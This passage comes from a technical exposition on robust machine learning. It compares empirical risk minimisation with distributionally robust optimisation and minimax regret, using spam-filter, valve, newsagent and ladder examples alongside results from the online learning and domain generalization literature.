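| 10,000 | at most 19 | at least 218 |
| 1,000,000 | at most 28 | at least 2,179 |

Even 2,179 mistakes in a million rounds is an error rate of only about 0.2%.

Breaking ties differently would avoid this particular trap. But *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) extends a result by Moïse Blanchard showing that, for some classes of VC dimension d, every learner that doesn't know μ has expected regret of at least order √(dT(1/σ − 1)), capped at order T. Unless σ is close to 1, ERM comes within logarithmic factors of this limit, so its slower rate is mostly due to not knowing μ. When some model is perfect, a learner that knows μ can keep its mistakes to about d·log(T/σ), as in the example with 16 errors.

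### When the adversary also chooses the labels

ERM's guarantee depends on the third condition. Even if all messages are identical, and so trivially i.i.d., an adversary can label each one the opposite of what ERM predicts. ERM then fails as follow-the-leader did on the alternating losses, with a regret of at least T/2.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can still work against an adversary when the learner adds random noise to its training data. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that adds fresh noise before each call to ERM. Labels and predictions are +1 or −1. For each past message, the learner draws a number G from the standard normal distribution and trains on y − G instead of the label y. A label of +1 therefore becomes a random number with mean 1, which is negative about 16% of the time.

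Suppose 51 of 101 identical messages were spam. ERM would always predict "spam" for the next one, but the noisy version would do so with a probability of only 54%, so the adversary gains little by choosing the opposite label. If 61 had been spam, that probability would be 98%. The noise therefore has little effect unless the evidence is nearly balanced.

Voitovych and colleagues prove that this learner's expected regret is at most of order d·√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors, for every base distribution and every σ. The learner calls ERM once per round and doesn't need to know μ, σ or T. Before this result, no efficient method was known to work with adversarial labels and an unknown base distribution. The bound is a factor of √d above the best possible. Chen and Yu's method, Hedge-Cover, removes that factor for squared loss, but it must track (2T + 1)ᵀ hypotheses, which is about 17 trillion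 for ten rounds.

The guarantee is still useless if the adversary can target inputs precisely enough. For a flat boundary over ten features, d is 11. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the regret after a million rounds is then below the trivial bound of a million only if 1/σ is below about 8,000.

### Which restrictions on the adversary are enough?

Smoothness limits the probability of every event, which is more than a learner needs. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) let the adversary choose from any given set of distributions and study when some learner can drive its average regret to zero.

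For threshold filters, only intervals of scores matter, because two thresholds disagree only about messages that score between them. Threshold filters are learnable exactly when there is a base distribution μ such that intervals with small probability under μ also have small probability under every permitted distribution, with the same bound for all of them. For example, suppose the adversary may use the density 1/(2√x) on scores between 0 and 1. This density is unbounded near zero, so it isn't σ-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution for any σ. But an interval of width w has probability at most √w, which goes to zero with w, so threshold filters are still learnable against this adversary.

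For general classes and adaptive adversaries, learnability depends on how long the adversary can keep presenting messages on which the models that fit the past disagree. A message is contested at depth 1 if some of these models label it spam and others label it legitimate. Given a small probability ε, a message is contested at depth k > 1 if, whichever label it turns out to have, the adversary can then give a probability of at least ε to messages contested at depth k − 1. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that the class is learnable if and only if, for every ε, there is a limit on the depth at which the adversary can still give a probability of at least ε to contested messages.

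Against thresholds with σ = 0.05, a uniform μ and ε = 0.01, the restricted adversary needs an interval at least 0.0005 wide to place a point inside it with 1% probability. To continue for k rounds regardless of the labels, it needs a starting interval of width (2ᵏ − 1) × 0.0005. This exceeds 1 for 11 rounds, so it can plan at most ten rounds, while the unrestricted midpoint adversary has no such limit.

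For filters that draw a flat boundary through several features, the condition for thresholds applies to the strips between parallel boundaries. An adaptive adversary is no better at preventing learning for these filters than an oblivious one, though it is for some other classes. A single learner works under every restriction that makes flat boundaries learnable, without being told which restriction applies. If some boundary is perfect, this learner considers all the boundaries that fit the past messages. It finds the region on the spam side of all of them and the region on the legitimate side of all of them, then gives each new message the label of the nearer region. With one feature, this means using the midpoint of the remaining interval, whereas plain ERM may use any boundary that fits.

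### A repeated game with known environments

We can limit which environments an adversary can use instead of how precisely it can aim. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) studies a game in which the set of environments is fixed and the adversary can only mix them. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner picks the parameters β of a model.
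2. The adversary picks non-negative weights that sum to 1, one for each environment.
3. The learner's loss is the risk of its model on that mixture, which is the weighted average of its risks in the environments.
4. The learner sees the mixture and can use it in later rounds.

The aim is low cumulative regret. ERM here means follow-the-leader, which chooses the parameters with the lowest total risk on all the mixtures so far. The loss has to be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

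In a small example, the model predicts a single number β. The right answer is always 0 in environment A and always 1 in environment B, and the loss is the squared error. If the adversary gives B a weight of λ, the risk is (β − λ)² plus a term that does not depend on β. ERM therefore plays the average of the past values of λ. In round t, its regret grows by (β − λ)²/t, which is at most 1/t. The total regret is at most 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and at most 14.4 after a million.

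Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that unless a single β minimises the risk in every environment, the adversary can force any learner's regret to grow like log T, even if the learner knows all the environments in advance. Their lower bound for the example is (1/32)·ln T, or about 0.2 after 1,000 rounds. Because the gap in the constants is large, another learner might do better than ERM by some factor, but no learner's regret can grow at a slower rate.

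The curvature is essential. On the alternating losses, follow-the-leader kept jumping between two models, but with squared loss it chooses the average of past rounds, which barely changes when one more is added to many. The theorem also does not cover deep networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

### Why ERM can be optimal here and still fail a one-shot test

Suppose the adversary in the example plays environment A for 999 rounds. ERM settles on β = 0 and has zero loss. In round 1,000, the adversary switches to B, and ERM's loss is 1, the highest possible.

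In environment B, ERM's regret is also 1, because β = 1 would have had no loss there. But its cumulative regret over the 1,000 rounds is only 0.001. The best single β in hindsight is 0.001, and it would have lost 0.999 in total, almost all of it in the last round. The switch hurts every model that did well in the first 999 rounds, so it adds little to ERM's cumulative regret.

A designer who cares only about round 1,000 should compare worst cases instead. Choosing β = ½ gives a loss of ¼ in either environment. But over the first 999 rounds, that choice would have lost about 250 in total, while ERM lost nothing. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the one-shot view suits safety-critical uses, where a single mistake can be fatal, and offer their view as a supplement for cases where changes in the environment aren't malicious.

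An adversary gains nothing by mixing environments in a one-shot game. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the risk in the worst single environment.

### An adversary that extrapolates

A future environment may not be a mixture of known ones. One way to model this is to let weights go below zero, to a minimum of −α, while still summing to 1. For instance, if environment B has more advertising mail than environment A, a weight of 1.2 on A and −0.2 on B describes mail with less advertising than A.

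The regret guarantee then no longer holds. In a version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof with α = 1, the risk is β² in environment A and β⁴ + β²/2 in environment B. Weighting A by 2 and B by −1 gives a combined risk of 1.5β² − β⁴, which does not curve upwards everywhere.

- If the learner picks a β between −1 and 1, the adversary uses these weights. The learner's loss is zero or more, while β = 2 would have scored −10.
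- If the learner picks any other β, the adversary plays A alone. The learner loses at least 1, while β = 0 would have lost nothing.

Whichever case is more common, one of the two fixed choices does far better than the learner, and the regret grows in proportion to T. If the adversary has to fix all its weights in advance, the best achievable regret is of order √T, and ERM with added random noise achieves it. But this method requires minimising a function that may have many local minima, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that guaranteeing regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard in this setting.

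It is debatable how much this tells us about real extrapolation, because a negative weight can produce negative "probabilities", and a real squared error can't be −10. Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open which model of extrapolation is right.

### Do specialised methods beat ERM on benchmarks?

Researchers in domain generalisation train a model on several environments, which they call domains, and test it on a new one. They have proposed many alternatives to ERM. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to compare them, tuning every method in the same way. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it covered 14 algorithms on seven image data sets and showed that most of the gains reported earlier came from inconsistent evaluation. No method reliably beat well-tuned ERM.

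In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) think the erratic results reflect how strongly each method limits the complexity of its models. Their bound for ERM treats domains as independent draws, so some of its terms shrink only as the number of domains grows, as in the guarantee for a filter sold to many companies. They conclude that a designer should use ERM with stronger limits on complexity than usual, and choose the strength of those limits by holding out whole domains.

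ERM's position has weakened a little since then. A common test is PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. Researchers train on three of the four styles and test on the fourth, and repeat this for each style. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these accuracies:

| Method | Average over the four styles | Lowest in any style |
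|---|---|---|
| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| MMD | 81.4% | 71.1% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 76.6% |
| ERM | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| DynMoE | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| SAGM | 86.4% | 80.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain, but here it does worse than ERM. SAGM is 2.6 points better than ERM on average and almost five points better in its worst style. DynMoE also beats ERM on average but is more than four points worse in its worst style, so ERM would do better than DynMoE if an adversary could pick the style.

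These gains can depend on the rest of the system. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method, SaCRL, had the best accuracy on PACS and two other data sets, by two to four points on average, when every method used the same frozen image features. But when the researchers retrained the whole network and tested on photographs, SaCRL reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that giving ERM information about the domain usually helped on PACS, but made little difference with the largest pretrained models.

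Some methods now beat ERM on some data sets, but only by a few points, and the choice of network can matter as much. These results don't measure robustness against an adversary, because the four styles in PACS were fixed before anyone trained these models.

### Declining to answer

An adversary defeats every model that cannot abstain if neither smoothness nor a known set of environments limits its choice of test cases. If the training mail is one message repeated, the company learns nothing about any other message. Even with varied training mail, a spammer who finds one message that the filter gets wrong can send it 10,000 times.

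*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a learner can still have a guarantee if it can decline to answer some test cases and sees the whole unlabelled batch before answering. The learner needs to see the batch to notice that the spammer has sent 10,000 copies of one bad message. A rule fixed in advance would either accept every copy or have to reject every message the filter might get wrong.

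The Rejectron algorithm starts with n labelled training messages drawn independently from a distribution P. Some model in the class labels every training and test message correctly. The adversary sees the training data, the trained filter and the algorithm, then picks n test messages. The target error rate is ε.

1. Run ERM on the training data to get a filter h.
2. Search the class for a rival model c that agrees with h on every training message but disagrees with it on as many of the test messages still accepted as possible.
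3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, reject every message on which h and c differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use h to label the messages that remain.

Step 2 is itself a call to ERM, on an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training message, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted test message, with the opposite of h's label. A model that disagrees with h on even one training message makes n + 1 errors there, more than it could avoid by disagreeing with h on every accepted test message. The ERM model therefore agrees with h on the training data and disagrees as often as possible on the test data. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

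Suppose a company has 1,000 training messages, none with a score between 0.4 and 0.6, and ERM picks a threshold of 0.5. The correct threshold is 0.42. A spammer notices this and makes 300 of the 1,000 test messages copies of one that scores 0.45. Another threshold, 0.41, fits the training data equally well but disagrees with the ERM threshold on all 300 copies. With ε = 0.1, Rejectron rejects every message scoring between 0.41 and 0.5. It does so without determining whether the copies are spam, because the training data are consistent with either label.

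The error guarantee has a short proof. Since h makes no training errors, it agrees with the correct model on every training message. If the accepted messages that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct model would be a suitable rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron also never rejects a training message. A rule built from at most 1/ε rivals that rejects none of n random messages from P will probably reject few new ones from P. With a smaller ε, there can be more rivals and so more rejections. Balancing the two, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the errors in the test batch and the rejections among n fresh messages from P are both at most

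ε\* = √( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + log₂(1/δ)/n,

whatever test batch the adversary chooses. For threshold filters with 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, this is 5.4%. For a flat boundary over ten features, it is 18% with 10,000 messages and 2.1% with a million.

The guarantee limits how many ordinary messages the filter rejects, but not how many of the adversary's. If the spammer replaces 30% of a batch of ordinary mail, Rejectron may reject up to about 35% of the batch. The error rate is a share of the whole batch, including rejected messages. If the filter rejects 90% of the batch, errors on 5.4% of the batch would mean that it misclassifies more than half of the messages it accepts for classification.

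Some of these errors and rejections are unavoidable. With i.i.d. test data and a perfect model in the class, ERM's error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. When an adversary chooses the test data, no learner can push errors and rejections below order √(d/n) for every class, so reducing them tenfold takes about 100 times as much data.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on images of handwritten letters. This version looks for unusual test cases without using labels. In one experiment, an adversary filled the test set with copies of images that the classifier got wrong. In another, the training set had only lower-case letters and the test set also had capitals. The method was highly accurate on the images it accepted, and it rejected most of the adversary's images and most of the capitals.

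The assumption of a perfect model is harder to satisfy. If the best model errs on a fraction η of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below order √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that when an adversary picks the test cases one by one, learning requires some link between the training labels and the test labels, and a perfect model is the simplest one.

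For test cases drawn from an arbitrary distribution, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a bound that allows for imperfect models, in classes that polynomials can approximate closely. The rate of accepted errors is at most

λ_test + R·(λ_train + e_train) + ε,

where λ_test and λ_train are a reference model's error rates in the test and in training, e_train is the trained model's own training error and R > 1 is a setting of the algorithm. With R = 10 and all three error rates at 1%, the bound is 21% plus ε. As in the factor-B bound, a small training error can grow by a fixed factor.

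Abstaining is useful only if someone can handle the rejected cases, and Rejectron also needs time to collect a batch. A company can hold suspicious mail for an hour, but an agent in the middle of a task has to act on what it sees. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to agents that learn by imitating an expert and then act in an environment that responds differently. Such an agent can stop partway through a task and hand it over to the expert.

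## Why weight environments by regret instead of by loss?

If a model cannot decline to answer, its designer has to choose a single model to use in every environment an adversary might pick. Suppose the designer can at least list those environments. Let Rₑ(f) be the risk of model f in environment e, R\*ₑ the lowest risk any allowed model achieves there, and pₑ the share of the training data that comes from e. The designer could then minimise any of three quantities.

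| Objective | Quantity to minimise over f | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | Σ pₑ·Rₑ(f) | Nothing, because each environment keeps its share of the training data |
| Highest loss (DRO) | max over e of Rₑ(f) | Pick the environment where f has the highest loss |
| Highest regret (minimax regret) | max over e of (Rₑ(f) − R\*ₑ) | Pick the environment where f falls furthest short of the best model for it |

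Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the general name for minimising the highest loss over a set of possible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls this set the ambiguity set and describes it as a family of distributions consistent with what the designer knows. If the set consists of a few known groups, such as the patients of several hospitals, the method is called group DRO. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) points out that group DRO requires the designer to know the true groups.

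Subtracting R\*ₑ doesn't change which model ERM chooses, because it lowers the average by the same constant for every model (Konti, Tschand et al., 2026, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*). When an adversary chooses the environment, the subtraction can change which environment is worst, and therefore which model the designer should choose.

### ERM and DRO under a bounded shift

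Suppose the test distribution lies at a distance d from the training distribution, again measured by how far probability has to travel on average. Let L limit how fast the loss can change as a case moves. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the regret under the test distribution for ERM and for DRO, where DRO guards against every distribution within a radius r of the training data. Both bounds include a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n and the difference between the lowest achievable losses under the two distributions. The remaining terms are

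- for ERM, L·d
- for DRO, L·max(d − r, 0) + Λ(r),

where Λ(r) is the most that a shift of size r can add to the loss of the best model for the training distribution. A larger radius reduces DRO's first term, which vanishes once r reaches d, but increases the penalty Λ(r).

DRO's smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee smaller regret. With unlimited data, ERM picks the best model for the training distribution, and a shift of size d adds at most Λ(d) to that model's loss. Λ(d) is never more than the sum of the two terms in DRO's bound, so ERM also satisfies that bound, whatever the radius.

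One of the paper's examples has the loss |1 − xz|. We can think of x as the setting of a valve, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and of z as the water pressure. The flow is xz and the target flow is 1. In training the pressure is always 1, so ERM opens the valve fully. If the pressure rises to 1.5, the flow overshoots by 0.5. A setting of 2/3 would have given zero loss, so ERM's regret is 0.5, which equals the L·d in its bound. DRO with a radius of 0.5 also opens the valve fully, because the worst case within that radius is a pressure of 0.5, and partly closing the valve would increase the loss there.

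Now let the adversary choose any pressure from 0.5 to 1.5. The setting with the lowest highest regret is 0.8.

| Valve setting | Loss at pressure 0.5 | Loss at pressure 1 | Loss at pressure 1.5 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM and DRO) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (minimax regret) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At a pressure of 0.5, every setting has a loss of at least 0.5. DRO concentrates on this environment, where the designer can achieve little, and does not reduce the avoidable overshoot at high pressure.

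### Noise that no model can remove

Random noise also makes some loss unavoidable. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. One environment always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is a single guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

| Guess | Loss, always 0.1 | Loss, fair coin | Highest loss | Regret, always 0.1 | Regret, fair coin | Highest regret |
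|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6, and minimising the highest regret selects 0.3. ERM also selects 0.3 unless more than 87.5% of the training data come from the coin.

The expected squared error of a guess is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance from the guess to the mean. The coin has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so every guess has an expected loss of at least 0.25 there. The guess 0.3 has a loss of 0.29, of which only 0.04 comes from its distance from the mean. If the second environment always yielded 0.5 instead, the losses there would fall to 0.04 for the guess 0.3 and 0.01 for the guess 0.6. Their highest losses across the two environments would then be 0.04 and 0.25, so DRO would select 0.3 too. The regrets would not change, since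 subtracting the lowest achievable loss cancels the variance, which means that the disagreement comes only from the noise.

The example also shows what weighting environments by regret means. If the designer can guess any number and the coin has weight q in the average loss, the best guess is 0.1 + 0.4q.

- Minimising the highest loss gives 0.5, which is ERM's answer for q = 1. The other environment gets no weight at all.
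- Minimising the highest regret gives 0.3, which is ERM's answer for q = ½. The regret is 0.04 in both environments.

Agarwal and Zhang show that such weights exist for any finite set of environments, provided the designer may randomise between models. Both robust objectives therefore amount to ERM on reweighted environments, but DRO gives more weight to environments where the loss is high for any reason, including noise.

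If one model is the best in every environment, its highest regret is zero, so any model that minimises the highest regret matches it in every environment. Minimising the highest loss, as DRO does, guarantees only that the loss in each environment is no higher than the best model's loss in its worst environment. A single noisy environment can raise this bound so much that it is nearly useless for the less noisy ones.

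Unequal information has the same effect as noise. Konti and colleagues study a medical setting in which each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. They prove that extra tests can only lower the best achievable loss, as long as the model can ignore them. Two groups drawn from the same population can therefore have different achievable losses, and group DRO may focus on patients whose tests predict the outcome poorly. Their full method reduced the loss in the worst-off group by up to 79% compared with earlier methods, though some of that improvement may come from how it shares information between groups rather than from its objective.

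### When regret changes the choice and when it doesn't

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, compare the three objectives on a problem from operations research. A newsagent buys papers at 0.1 each, sells them at 2, and must order before knowing demand. In the data, demand averages about 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. The adversary can replace the demand distribution with any other within a fixed distance, which is enough to move the average by 10.

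| Objective | Papers ordered | Expected profit in the worst case | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Compared with ERM, DRO improves the worst-case profit by only 0.21 and raises the highest regret by almost half. Minimax regret has a worst-case profit about 1 unit lower than DRO's, but its highest regret is 65% lower. An unsold paper wastes 0.1 and a missed sale forgoes 1.9, so ordering too few papers is the more expensive mistake. DRO orders fewer because it optimises for low demand, when profits are low whatever the newsagent does. With a higher purchase price, minimax regret can order fewer papers than ERM.

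In other problems, ERM already minimises the highest regret. Suppose a model predicts one number θ with squared loss. Its regret is the squared distance between θ and the mean outcome. If an adversary can move the mean by δ in either direction, the highest regret is smallest when θ is in the middle, at the training mean, which is also the ERM solution. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that this holds for all strictly convex quadratic losses and shifts of any size, if the adversary can shift the data in every direction. For other smooth losses with a single ERM solution, ERM and minimising the highest regret give nearly the same answer when the shift is small. In these cases, a designer gains little from the extra work of computing regret.

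### Savage's criterion

Minimax regret goes back to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage about the decision theory of Abraham Wald, who had proposed minimising the highest loss. In his later book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage called regret "loss" because he thought the word "regret" sounded emotional and suggested that the person eventually finds out what they missed.

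Savage objected to Wald's rule mainly because it can make evidence worthless. In his example, a person has a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1. Using it means a loss of 10 from injuries if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. The person can also use a test that gives the right answer 99% of the time.

| Policy | Loss if defective | Loss if sound | Highest loss | Highest regret |
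|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace the ladder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Use it only if it passes the test | 1.09 | −0.98 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

A person who minimises the highest regret follows the test, but one who minimises the highest loss replaces the ladder whatever the test shows, as they would with any test that can pass a defective ladder. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) reports a similar contrast for medical trials. Minimising the highest loss ignores the trial data, while in common balanced designs minimising the highest regret roughly amounts to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

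Savage also discusses a coin example from Hodges and Lehmann that anticipates Agarwal and Zhang's. A person watches n tosses of a coin with an unknown chance p of heads, then gives a forecast for the next toss and pays the squared error. The unavoidable part of the loss is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 for a fair coin. A forecast of ½ always has an expected loss of exactly 0.25, and no other rule has a lower highest loss, so minimising it means ignoring all the tosses. Minimising the highest regret instead gives the forecast

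h + (½ − h)/(1 + √n),

where h is the share of heads so far. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, this is 0.86.

Savage also had reservations about the minimax regret rule. After 100 tosses, its highest regret is 0.0021, compared with 0.0025 for simply forecasting h. But h has lower regret whenever p is outside the range from about 0.29 to 0.71. For p = 0.9, the regret of h is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax regret rule. Reducing regret slightly in the worst environment can therefore increase it by more in many others, and minimising the highest loss can have the same effect. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that somebody will pick the worst environment on purpose.

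### A benchmark that misleads

Minimising the highest loss sometimes seems to give the better answer. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with three models and two environments, shown here with one of their constants set to 0.01.

| Model | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

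Minimax regret selects B, and DRO selects C. Compared with C, model B is better by 0.01 in environment 1 and worse by 0.5 in environment 2. Agarwal and Zhang call C arguably the right choice, and they seem to be right.

Model A causes the problem. It is perfect in environment 1 and useless in environment 2, so neither objective selects it, but it sets the benchmark for environment 1 at zero. B and C therefore both have a regret of about 0.5 there, and minimax regret selects B because its regret is 0.01 lower. Without A, the benchmark rises to 0.5. The highest regret is then 0.5 for B and 0.01 for C, so minimax regret selects C. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases can arise when the best models differ greatly between environments, possibly because some of them overfit.

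### How an added option can reverse a choice

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because adding an option that the rule does not select can change which of the others it selects. Suppose the designer first has only models f and g, and then someone adds h.

| Model | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Highest regret without h | Highest regret with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
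| f | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| g | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| h | 9 | 0 | – | 9 |

Without h, the lowest loss in environment 2 is 3, so f has a regret of 3 there and minimax regret selects f. Adding h lowers the minimum loss to zero and raises f's regret to 6, so minimax regret selects g, although the losses of f and g have not changed. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compared it to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. ERM and DRO cannot produce this reversal, because they score each model by its own losses.

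He nevertheless defended the criterion as a rule of thumb for when nobody can say which option is best. He also thought that a reversal could be reasonable for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might settle on duck after learning that goose was available, because the new option changes what each member would be giving up. Later, however, in the preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

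Manski argues that breaking an axiom matters only if it makes the decision maker worse off. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. When there is only one minimax regret choice, no other option dominates it. In the example, g is better than f in environment 2 and worse in environment 1, so switching to g is not a plain mistake. This argument shows that the criterion avoids one kind of error, but many bad choices are also undominated, including model B in the previous example.

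Other defenders replace the axiom with a weaker one. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes eight axioms by Jörg Stoye that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option cannot change the choice between the old ones if, in every environment, some old option is at least as good as the new one. If h had losses of (9, 3), it would meet this condition and f would still win. With losses of (9, 0), h beats both old models in environment 2, so this axiom allows a reversal.

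The objection is weaker if the designer learns something from h. If h shows that a loss of zero is possible in environment 2, then f's loss of 6 there is more avoidable than it seemed, and it makes sense to reconsider f. But if the designer already knew this, adding h to the list gives no new reason to prefer g. In machine learning, the list is the model class, which the designer chooses, so enlarging a neural network can change the ranking of models that were already available.

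Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevents reversals, because each model's score then depends only on its own losses, as in DRO. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) subtracts each group's Bayes risk, the lowest risk any rule could achieve, which doesn't depend on the model class. But Bayes risk is usually harder to estimate than the loss of the best model in a given class.

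In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) raise a different objection, which also applies to minimising the highest loss. A designer using a minimax rule decides before any data arrive what to do with each possible data set, and may no longer want to follow that plan after seeing the data. The plan is the one a Bayesian would choose if their initial probabilities for the environments were the worst ones for the designer. Those probabilities depend on the available options and the criterion, and the designer may not find them believable. They are easier to accept when a real adversary chooses the environment, because the adversary would try to bring about the worst case.

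### What the objective needs

DRO requires only a set of environments, but minimising the highest regret also requires a figure for the best achievable loss in each one.

Training by regret doesn't protect against an environment missing from the set, but adding every conceivable environment doesn't help. If a message is spam in one environment and legitimate in another, a perfect model exists for each, so any single model has a regret of at least ½ in one of them. The designer then learns nothing about how to label that message.

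Regret subtracts a benchmark from the loss in each environment, namely the best achievable loss there. If the benchmark is the same in every environment, regret and loss select the same model. An equal error in all the benchmarks therefore doesn't change which model is selected, and only differences between the errors matter. In the noise example, the true benchmark for the coin is 0.26, the loss of the better guess. A designer who estimated it at 0.10 would still choose 0.3, but one who estimated it below 0.08 would switch to 0.6. An estimate that is too high causes the opposite problem, because it makes avoidable loss look unavoidable. Konti and colleagues therefore lower their estimate for each group by a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with fewer patients.

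The designer also has to choose a benchmark for measuring regret. Fiechtner and Blanchet distinguish ex-ante regret, which compares a model with the best single choice for the whole distribution, from ex-post regret, which compares it with the best choice for each outcome. Someone who knew how every coin toss would land could guess 0 or 1 correctly each time and have no loss. Ex-post regret in the coin environment therefore equals loss, and the designer again chooses 0.6. Ex-ante regret subtracts the loss that noise makes unavoidable, but for some simple losses even computing a model's highest ex-ante regret is NP-hard, while the corresponding DRO problem remains tractable.

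## How are regret weights computed from a fixed data set?

If a designer has data from a known list of environments, a fairly simple loop can find the weights for minimising the highest regret. Agarwal and Zhang describe it as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses a weight for each environment to maximise the weighted average of the model's regrets. The second player is part of the training program and stands in for a real adversary.

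1. For each environment e, run ERM on that environment's data alone. The average loss of the resulting model is the benchmark, an estimate of the best achievable loss R\*ₑ.
2. Give all m environments the same weight, 1/m.
3. Choose the model f with the lowest weighted average loss.
4. Subtract each environment's benchmark from the loss of f there, which gives its regret.
5. Multiply each environment's weight by exp(η·regret), where η is the step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
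6. Go back to step 3, and stop after T rounds.

Here is one update with three environments and a step size of 5:

| Environment | Regret | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 7.39 | 0.73 |

This is Hedge's update with the sign reversed, since it moves weight towards high regret rather than low loss. If the regrets stayed the same, a second update would give weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93, and environment C would soon have almost all the weight. But the program refits the model after each update. The new model usually does better in C and worse elsewhere, so weight moves back towards the other environments.

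Each refit solves a weighted ERM problem by choosing the model f that minimises Σ qₑ·Rₑ(f), where qₑ is the current weight of environment e and Rₑ(f) is the average loss of f on the data from e. The benchmarks affect the weights but, as with plain ERM, they don't affect which model is chosen for given weights. A designer can therefore use any existing training program that accepts a weight for each example.

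### Why the loop works

The last model the loop chooses can be bad. Suppose model f has regret 0 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, while model g has regret 0.2 in the first and 0 in the second. With equal weights, ERM picks g. This raises the first environment's weight until it passes 2/3, when ERM switches to f. The weight then shifts towards the second environment until ERM switches back to g. Over many rounds, ERM picks f about a third of the time. Choosing between the models at random in those proportions gives an expected regret of 0.133 in both environments, whereas the highest regret is 0.2 for g alone and 0.4 for f alone.

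The loop therefore outputs a random choice among the models from all T rounds. For losses such as the squared error, averaging their predictions works at least as well.

The proof that this mixture is nearly optimal uses the guarantee for Hedge. Let v be the lowest maximum regret that any mixture of models can achieve, and suppose all regrets lie between 0 and 1.

1. The best mixture has a regret of at most v in every environment, and so under any weights. The ERM model does at least as well under the current weights, so its weighted regret is at most v in every round.
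2. By Hedge's guarantee, the weighted regret, averaged over the rounds, is at most √(ln m/(2T)) below the average regret in the single worst environment.
3. The mixture's highest regret is therefore at most v + √(ln m/(2T)).

With three environments, 1,000 rounds and a step size of about 0.09, the last term is 0.023. The step size of 5 in the table makes the update easy to see, but it is too large for this guarantee to be useful.

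### How much data the method needs

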